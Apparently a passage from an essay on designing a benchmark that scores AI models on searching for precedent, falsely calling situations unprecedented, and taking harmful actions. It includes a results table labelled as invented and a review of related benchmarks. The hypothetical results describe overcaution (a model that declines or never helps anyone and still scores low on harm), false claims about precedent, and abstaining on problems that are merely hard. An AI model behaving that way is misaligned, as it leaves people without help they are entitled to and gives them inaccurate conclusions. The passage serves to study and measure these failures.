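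| Measure (invented numbers) | Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless search | 100 | 2% | 95% | 0% |
| Missed search | 300 | 70% | 2% | 100% |
| False claim of being unprecedented | 200 | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| False claim of precedent | 200 | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Best action taken | 400 | 260 | 325 | 0 |
| Harmful action taken | 400 | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Average harm | 400 | 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

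Model B's average harm comes from 15 harmful actions and 60 delays or refusals: (15 × 20 + 60 × 1) / 400 = 0.9. Model C makes no false claims and does almost as well on harm, although it never helps anyone. The number of best actions shows this, so a tester should always report it next to the errors.

Model B causes the least harm, but it wrongly says there is no precedent in 20% of the cases that have one. It seems to treat an empty search as proof that no precedent exists. Model A makes the same mistake in 15% of these cases. With 200 items, a five-point gap could easily be chance, so the tester would need more items to say which model makes the mistake more often.

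Comparing the versions helps to explain the errors. If model B missed 2% of the searches without time words and about as many with them, it wasn't depending on those words. A rise in another model's missed searches from 5% to 40% when the tester removed the time words would show that it was relying on them. If a model falsely calls situations unprecedented almost as often when it has a person to ask, it is either not asking or not using the replies.

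### What existing benchmarks cover

Existing benchmarks cover many parts of this test separately. The audit by Pathirage and Srijomkwan comes closest because it scores both searching and abstaining, but it has no unprecedented cases and gives the model nobody to ask. It also lists its multiple-choice options in a fixed order, which can affect the results. Trinh and colleagues' benchmark tests whether agents ask for missing information, and Tang and colleagues' planning tasks measure the loss from a bad plan.

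AbstentionBench covers more kinds of unanswerable question. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), they include questions whose answer nobody knows, questions with a false premise and questions whose answer has changed since training. It pairs them with answerable ones, so a model can't score well by always declining. But declining is the right response to a changed fact only if the model can't look it up; a model with a search tool should search instead. The paper also notes that its own trained model abstains both on problems that have no answer and on problems that are too hard for it. A model can therefore do well at abstaining without distinguishing between the two kinds of problem.

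None of these benchmarks presents the same case with and without a precedent to find, then scores both the model's conclusion and the harm from what it does next. No other benchmark published by October 2026 appears to do so either. A tester could start with a few dozen well-documented events that were the first of their kind, and a search tool that shows only what was available on a chosen date.
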